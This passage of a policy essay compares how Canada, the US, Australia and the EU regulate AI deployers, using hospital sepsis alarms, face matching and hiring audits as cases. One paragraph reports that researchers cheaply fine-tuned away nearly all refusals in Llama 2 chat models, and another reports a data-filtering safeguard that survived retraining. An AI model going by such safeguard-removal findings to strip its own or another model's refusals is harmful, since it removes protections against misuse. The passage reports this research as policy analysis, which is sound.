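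The Act sets a higher bar for becoming the provider of the underlying model. The law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models* that this happens only if a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and that the new duties cover only the modification. A hospital that trains a chatbot further on its discharge letters would probably not take over the model seller's duties, but it could still become the provider of the triage system it builds with the result.

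Making the hospital responsible is sensible, because the hospital chose the use and can see its effects. The US Congress could copy the rule for private hospitals, and probably for public ones if the rule covered both. Australia could do the same for hospitals that are corporations. Canada would have more trouble, because its judges look for a law's dominant purpose and would probably see a rule on how hospitals work, even if the law called the hospital a seller.

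### Models that anyone can download

Sellers lose control of open-weight models after release. The weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine a model's behaviour. Once a company publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can copy the model and run it without the company's knowledge.

Duties that apply before release still work. The company is known, has the only copy of the model, and decides when to publish it. A lawmaker can require the company to test the model, document the results, or withhold the model if it fails. The company can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of a small model's training data, and the model still lacked that knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on such text.

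Training a model to refuse requests is a less durable safeguard. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed nearly all the refusals from Meta's Llama 2 chat models, using one graphics processor and less than $200 per model. A duty to add safeguards before release therefore protects against casual misuse, but not against someone with modest skills who wants to remove the safeguards.

After a company releases an open model, it has as little control over the model as a seller has over a program running on a disconnected computer, and it usually doesn't know who has a copy. A duty to monitor how customers use the model would mostly be impossible to obey.

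Lawmakers still have some control over open models through the companies that host or distribute them. Many organisations will use an open model through a cloud company, because the largest models need expensive computers. That cloud company is a seller, and lawmakers can require it to keep logs or block an account. Websites that distribute weights can also remove a dangerous model, though not the copies that people have already made.

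Hospitals have good reasons to prefer running a model on their own machines. Patients' records stay in the building, and the hospital decides when the model changes, so the results of a local test stay valid for longer. But the hospital has to find and fix every problem itself.

Article 25 exempts free and open-source tools from the duty to make a written agreement, but not general-purpose models, so publishers of open models are not entirely exempt. It is less clear how a hospital would get a signature from a company whose model it had downloaded.

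These later controls miss a large amount of capability. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on December 3 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. If a legislature could only make companies monitor the models they host, it would control a new ability for perhaps three to seven months before people could download something similar.

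Even that delay hardly matters for sepsis or triage. Llama 3, one of the models British volunteers used in Bean and colleagues' study of medical advice, already had open weights. The delay matters more for cyberattacks, because it gives defenders time to find and repair weaknesses first.

Enforcing a duty before release also requires legal power over the company that publishes the model. The best open model comes from a Chinese company, and a hospital in Ontario can download it even if that company has no office, contract or customer in Canada. Parliament could forbid Canadian cloud companies to host the model, but the hospital could still run a copy on its own computers.

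### Who is bound for one sepsis alarm

The table shows who would owe duties to protect patients if a hospital bought a sepsis alarm, built one, or let its doctors type readings into a general chatbot. It covers only national and EU laws on products and AI, leaving out privacy law, funding conditions, and state and provincial rules. For the EU, it assumes that the AI Act's new dates have arrived and that any alarm the hospital buys is a new model.

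| | The hospital buys an alarm | The hospital builds an alarm | Doctors ask a general chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | The manufacturer, and the hospital for reporting serious incidents | Nobody | Nobody, unless the seller represents the chatbot as medical |
| United States | The seller, if the alarm counts as a device, and the hospital for reporting deaths and serious injuries | Probably nobody in practice, though the law is unsettled | Nobody, unless the seller intends a medical use |
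| Australia | The company that supplies it, and the hospital for reporting serious incidents | Probably the hospital, if it is a corporation | Nobody for the medical advice, though the chatbot's provider has online safety duties |
| European Union | The manufacturer and the hospital | The hospital, under the conditions for in-house devices | Nobody for a doctor's own question, but the hospital if it adopts the chatbot as its alarm |

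## Reaching deployers through funding, contracts and shared legislation

When a Canadian hospital writes its own sepsis alarm, no federal product law applies. But federal money helps pay for the hospital, and a government can attach conditions to money it doesn't have to give. It can also set rules for its own purchases, or persuade other governments to pass the same law. A government that has power over deployers can regulate them directly, although several such governments have passed laws that have done very little so far.

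### Money with conditions

The *Canada Health Act* (1984) sets the best-known Canadian funding conditions. The federal government sends the provinces more than $50 billion a year for health care, and a province can lose part of its share if its public insurance plan fails one of five criteria, such as covering every resident. If a province lets doctors charge patients extra for insured services, the federal government must deduct the amount charged from its payment. Several provinces allowed these charges when the act passed, and all of them had stopped within about three years.

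The Supreme Court of Canada held in 1991 that withholding federal money from a provincial matter does not amount to regulating it. Parliament could therefore probably reduce a province's transfer if its hospitals used AI alarms that nobody had tested on local patients, though Quebec governments have long objected to this use of federal money. This condition would apply whether a hospital had bought its alarm, built it itself or adopted a chatbot, because it would concern the hospital's work rather than a sale.

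Enforcement would be harder than it is for extra charges, because an untested alarm has no dollar amount on which to base a deduction. The act also lets Ottawa deduct money for breaches of the five broader criteria, but Ottawa has preferred to negotiate. A deduction would also reduce the whole province's health budget, while the hospital that skipped the test might lose nothing.

In the United States, a condition on federal funding can be unconstitutional if it puts too much pressure on a state. Such conditions must also be clear and relate to the purpose of the money. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 per cent of certain highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), Congress had told states to extend Medicaid, the insurance programme for people on low incomes, or risk losing all their existing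 Medicaid money, which was more than 10 per cent of the average state's budget. Seven justices found this coercive. The Court did not say how much a state can lose before a condition becomes coercive.

Congress can avoid that question by paying deployers directly and attaching conditions to the money. Nearly every American hospital takes money from Medicare, the federal insurance for older people. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Court let the government require vaccination for staff at facilities that took Medicare or Medicaid money. A 2024 federal rule applied a similar condition to AI. It required health providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk of discrimination from software that supports their decisions about patients, regardless of who made the software.

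### Police grants and face matching

The *Facial Recognition Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July 2025, would tie police funding to rules on face matching. Officers could not search or arrest anyone on the basis of a match alone. They would need a court order to search arrest or driving licence photographs, with exceptions such as emergencies and identifying the dead. A judge could issue the order only for serious violent felonies. Under these rules, police in Kentucky could not have run the search that led to Alain Vizcay Osorio's arrest, because they were investigating check fraud.

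If a state or local government substantially failed to comply, the Attorney General would have to cut its share of the main federal police grant by 15 per cent the following year. Congress provides a few hundred million dollars a year for that programme, while state and local governments spend well over $100 billion on police. The cut is so small that courts would be unlikely to call it coercive and a police chief who values face matching could easily accept it, and a force that receives no grant would lose no money.

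The bill has stronger penalties. Courts would have to exclude evidence from unlawful searches, and a person whom police unlawfully tried to identify could sue for at least $50,000 per violation. However, these penalties are not conditions of the grant, and the bill orders every police force to follow the rules whether or not it takes the money. This part could therefore be challenged as commandeering the states. The provisions most at risk require state judges and prosecutors to file yearly reports and a state agency to audit the police. The bill also removes the states' immunity from lawsuits, which Congress generally cannot do under its commerce power.

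Congress could avoid most of these problems by making grants conditional on following the rules and waiving immunity. But police forces could refuse the money and ignore the rules. Congress would have to offer a lot more money to persuade them, and threatening to take away existing grants would bring back the question in *NFIB*.

### Australian grants

Section 96 of the Australian Constitution lets Parliament give money to any state "on such terms and conditions as the Parliament thinks fit". In 1942 the High Court upheld grants that went only to states that gave up their own income tax. The court has never developed a limit on coercive grants like the American one, so the Commonwealth could probably attach conditions to hospital grants that it might struggle to impose directly under the *Melbourne Corporation* limit.

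National rules on hospital funding already reduce payments when patients acquire certain complications during their stay. A rule like this gives a hospital a reason to drop a bad alarm, wherever it came from, even if regulators don't know the alarm exists. But the reduction is the same whether bad software or a shortage of nurses caused the complication. Police are harder to influence this way, because the states pay for most policing out of their general budgets.

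In *Canada's AI Coordination Gap*, Naglie (2026), a former Ontario finance ministry adviser, proposes making some federal programme funding conditional on provinces adopting common AI standards. The existing federal-provincial committee on internal trade would negotiate the standards. The aim is to let a company satisfy every province with one set of documents. That would help sellers and might improve the information that hospitals receive, but a province could meet the standards and still have no rule on who must respond to an alarm.

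### Governments as customers

A government doesn't need power over anyone else to decide how its own departments buy and use AI. Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in place since 2019, applies when software makes or supports decisions about people, such as whether to grant a benefit. The process has four main steps:

1. The department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, about the system and the people it affects.
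2. The answers place the system in one of four levels of impact.
3. The department meets the requirements for that level. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision.
4. The department publishes the assessment.

The directive covers software that departments write as well as software they buy. But according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What's Next After AIDA?*, such instruments are not strictly law. A department that ignores one may face an audit, closer supervision or a tighter budget. The Treasury Board can also change the directive without a vote in Parliament, which lets the government act quickly but also lets a later government weaken the rules without delay.

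Departments have been slow to publish assessments. In 2024 Joanna Redden and Fenwick McKelvey, two Canadian researchers, wrote in Western News that a register Redden's team had built with the Public Law Project, a British charity, listed 303 AI applications in Canadian government agencies. Departments had published only 18 assessments in the directive's first five years. The figures don't give a compliance rate, because many of the 303 systems made no decisions about individuals and the directive doesn't apply to provincial or city governments. Still, 18 is a small number for a government of that size.

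Contracts can give a customer rights that no general law provides. A health ministry could refuse to buy any alarm that lacks a silent test mode, or require the seller to hand over its logs after a death. Small hospitals would benefit most, since they have little bargaining power alone. But a hospital has no contract to rely on when a doctor opens a free chatbot, and no seller to bargain with when it builds its own alarm. Large customers can also use their power to remove safeguards, as the US Department of Defense tried to do with Anthropic.

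### One text, several parliaments

The Australian Consumer Law is a single text that nine governments share. The Commonwealth Parliament enacted it as a schedule to a federal act, and each state and territory passed its own act applying the text as local law. Together these acts cover businesses that the Commonwealth might not be able to regulate alone, such as partnerships.

Australia's nine governments control changes to their shared consumer law through a contract-like agreement, the Council of Australian Governments' *Intergovernmental Agreement for the Australian Consumer Law* (2019). Any of them can propose an amendment. After three months of consultation they vote, and a government that doesn't respond counts as voting yes unless it is in an election period. The Commonwealth may introduce the amendment only if four other governments agree, including at least three states. Federal and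 state regulators share enforcement. A government can leave on six months' notice. The first agreement dates from July 2009, and the law took effect 18 months later, in January 2011.

The Australian Consumer Law already covers AI products. The Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) found the law generally well suited to them, but recommended clarifying whether software counts as a good or a service and who counts as its manufacturer. However, the law mostly imposes duties on sellers, so it does little for a suspect whom the police have wrongly identified.

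Australia's workplace safety laws are a better test of shared rules on use, because they bind whoever runs the workplace. The country's governments agreed on a model text, but each parliament passes and amends its own version, and Victoria never adopted the model. The law firm Maddocks (2026) reported that respondents to a review of these laws were dissatisfied with how far the laws had drifted apart in 15 years. The completed review recommends a national strategy on AI, covering risks such as surveillance and software that sets the pace of work, according to the Australian Council of Trade Unions' *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026). Every parliament would still have to pass its own amendments to turn that strategy into law.

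Canadian provinces could copy the consumer law's technique, within limits. The Supreme Court held in 1951 that Parliament and a provincial legislature cannot hand their lawmaking powers to each other. But a legislature can adopt another's rules, including later changes to them. Parliament did this with provincial trucking rules, and the Court upheld the scheme in 1968. If Ontario had rules on hospital AI, Manitoba could therefore apply them.

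The closest Canadian attempt was a plan for several provinces to pass the same securities act, alongside a federal one, with a council of ministers approving changes. The Supreme Court upheld the plan unanimously in 2018 because every legislature remained free to depart from it. The governments never launched it, and the body preparing it closed in 2021. Shared building codes have been more successful. A federal body publishes a national model, and provinces adopt it with local changes. A model code for hospital AI could work the same way, but it would bind hospitals only in provinces that adopted it. Provinces are currently working separately. Manitoba, for example, opened its own consultation on AI in March 2026 (Singh, 2026, *Manitoba launches consultations on AI regulation*).

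### Ontario's unfinished law

Ontario has the power over hospitals that Parliament lacks, and in 2024 it seemed to use that power. Bill 194 took six months to pass. One of the acts it created, the Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2024), covers public bodies that use AI, whether they buy a system, build it or use a publicly available one. These bodies must tell the public about the system, manage its risks and, in some cases, assign a person to oversee it. As written, the act would apply to all three versions of the sepsis alarm.

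But the duties apply only to bodies and circumstances that the government names in regulations, and it has not named any. In March 2026 the law firm Hicks Morley noted that the province had made regulations on cyber security and children's data but not on AI (Hicks Morley's *New Public Sector Cybersecurity Governance & Student Digital Information Transparency Obligations* (2026)). In September, according to the OECD's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2026), the act's benefits still depended on the government approving regulations. Since July 2026 an Ontario hospital has had to report a critical cyber incident within 72 hours of confirming it, but the act does not require it to report that its alarm missed a hundred patients.

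Christopher Parsons, of the Ontario privacy commissioner's office, called the act "no more than an empty shell" (Urosevic, *Ontario’s AI Law is an ‘empty shell’, privacy watchdog warns*, 2026). His office and the provincial human rights commission published their own principles in January 2026. The principles are not binding, but according to Lerners' *AI Governance Reimagined* (2026), the two bodies will use them to judge how organisations adopt AI. Public bodies must still obey ordinary privacy law, under which the commissioner's office has already ruled on a university's use of exam-monitoring software.

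Regulations would solve only part of the problem. Under the act, breaking a rule does not invalidate a decision, and the act creates no duty of care that an injured patient could rely on in a lawsuit. Unless the regulations add penalties, a hospital that ignored them would mostly risk embarrassment and pressure from the ministry that funds it.

### Quebec, Colorado and New South Wales

Quebec's rules have been in force since September 2023. If a business or public body uses personal information to make a fully automated decision about someone, it must tell that person. On request, it must also explain the main reasons and let the person put their case to an employee who can review the decision. Businesses that break Quebec's privacy law face large fines.

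The rule covers only decisions that software makes alone. If hiring software rejects an applicant without human involvement, the employer owes all of these duties. But if a recruiter clicks "confirm" on two hundred rejections in one morning, the employer can argue that a person made the decisions. A sepsis alarm also falls outside the rule, because a nurse or doctor decides how to respond.

Colorado's new law, which replaced the state's 2024 AI act, is broader on this point. Its duties apply when software "materially influences" an important decision about a consumer (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026), so the recruiter's click would not by itself take the employer outside the law. However, the legislature dropped the earlier act's duty to take reasonable care against discrimination and its yearly impact assessments.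 The new law mainly requires disclosure and record-keeping, and gives some rights to the people affected. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*).

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the state may not be able to enforce it then. LawFuel reports that a stay in xAI's lawsuit also covers the new law and lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI does not have to make that request until the state has finished writing its rules.

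New South Wales has treated AI as a workplace safety issue. A 2026 act makes clear that an employer's general duty to protect workers covers risks from algorithms, AI and online platforms. Employers must also consider whether the way software allocates work puts anyone's health at risk. Union officials would be able to require help in inspecting a system if they suspect a breach. The act also binds government agencies, and the law firm Holding Redlich says it creates Australia's first express statutory duty aimed at such systems (*Managing the use of Digital Work Systems in government agencies* (2026)).

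These duties had not started by June 2026. According to SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines*, the regulator must consult the public and then publish guidelines on the unions' new power, and the duties cannot start until at least a month after that. The act also protects workers rather than the people they serve. It could help a nurse whose rostering software gives her too many patients, but it gives those patients no rights of their own.

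### What employers did in New York City

New York City has the longest record of enforcing a rule on a particular use of AI. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor, publish the results and notify candidates.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the audit reports and notices required by New York City's Local Law 144, searching as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An employer that decides it is exempt publishes nothing, so investigators cannot distinguish it from one that ignores the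 law.

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)). City officials had found one problem among 32 companies, but the auditors found 17 possible violations among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city accepted most of the audit's recommendations (DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

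Full compliance might not reveal much discrimination either. The audits report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most successful group. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance does not distinguish between a ratio for each job and one for all jobs together. Suppose a tool screens 200 men and 200 women for two jobs:

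| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6 for women |
| Receptionist | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.33 for men |
| Both jobs together | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 1.0 |

American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The ratios for both jobs are well below that, but the combined ratio looks perfect. The guidance also lets a vendor pool data from many employers for an audit, which can hide differences between employers in the same way. So a use rule depends partly on what the seller records and shares, as the applicants suing Workday have found.

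New York City wrote a narrow definition, left employers to apply it and relied on complaints from applicants, who rarely know that software rejected them. Its experience therefore doesn't show that use rules always fail. A hospital regulator that already inspects wards would be better placed to check an AI rule. But a legislature that leaves the problem to a province or a city cannot assume that anyone there will check compliance.

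### How much of the gap is filled

In autumn 2026, the AI-specific rules on use covered some deployers and missed others in the same line of work:

| Deployer | AI-specific rule on its use |
|---|---|
| Ontario hospital with a sepsis alarm | None in force |
| Ontario ministry that ranks benefit claims with software | The province's own AI directive |
| Canadian federal department that does the same | The Directive on Automated Decision-Making |
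| Montreal employer whose software rejects applicants unaided | Notice, reasons and a chance of review |
| Montreal employer whose recruiter approves each rejection | Probably none |
| Denver employer that relies heavily on a score | None until January 2027, with enforcement on hold |
| New York City employer that does the same | A yearly audit and notice, if the tool falls within the definition |
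| Sydney warehouse that allocates shifts by algorithm | The general safety duty, with specific ones still to start |

According to the Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act* page, the province's directive covers ministries and provincial agencies, so it does not bind hospitals or city police. Existing rules mostly give people information about a decision. Few require a deployer to test a system on its own patients or applicants, which the sepsis studies suggest matters most.

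It is also hard to know how many systems the rules miss. In November 2025 the Canadian government published a register of more than 400 federal AI systems, some still in development. The researchers' list has 303, but comparing the two doesn't show how fast use has grown, because the researchers relied on public information and also looked beyond the federal government. Neither list has much information about private clinics or employers.

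New York City requires its agencies to list their algorithmic tools every year. A state audit criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own systems, and a city spokesperson responded that the March 2026 list documented a record number of tools (Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026)). The record could mean that agencies use more AI or that they report it more honestly, and without outside checks the city can't tell which.
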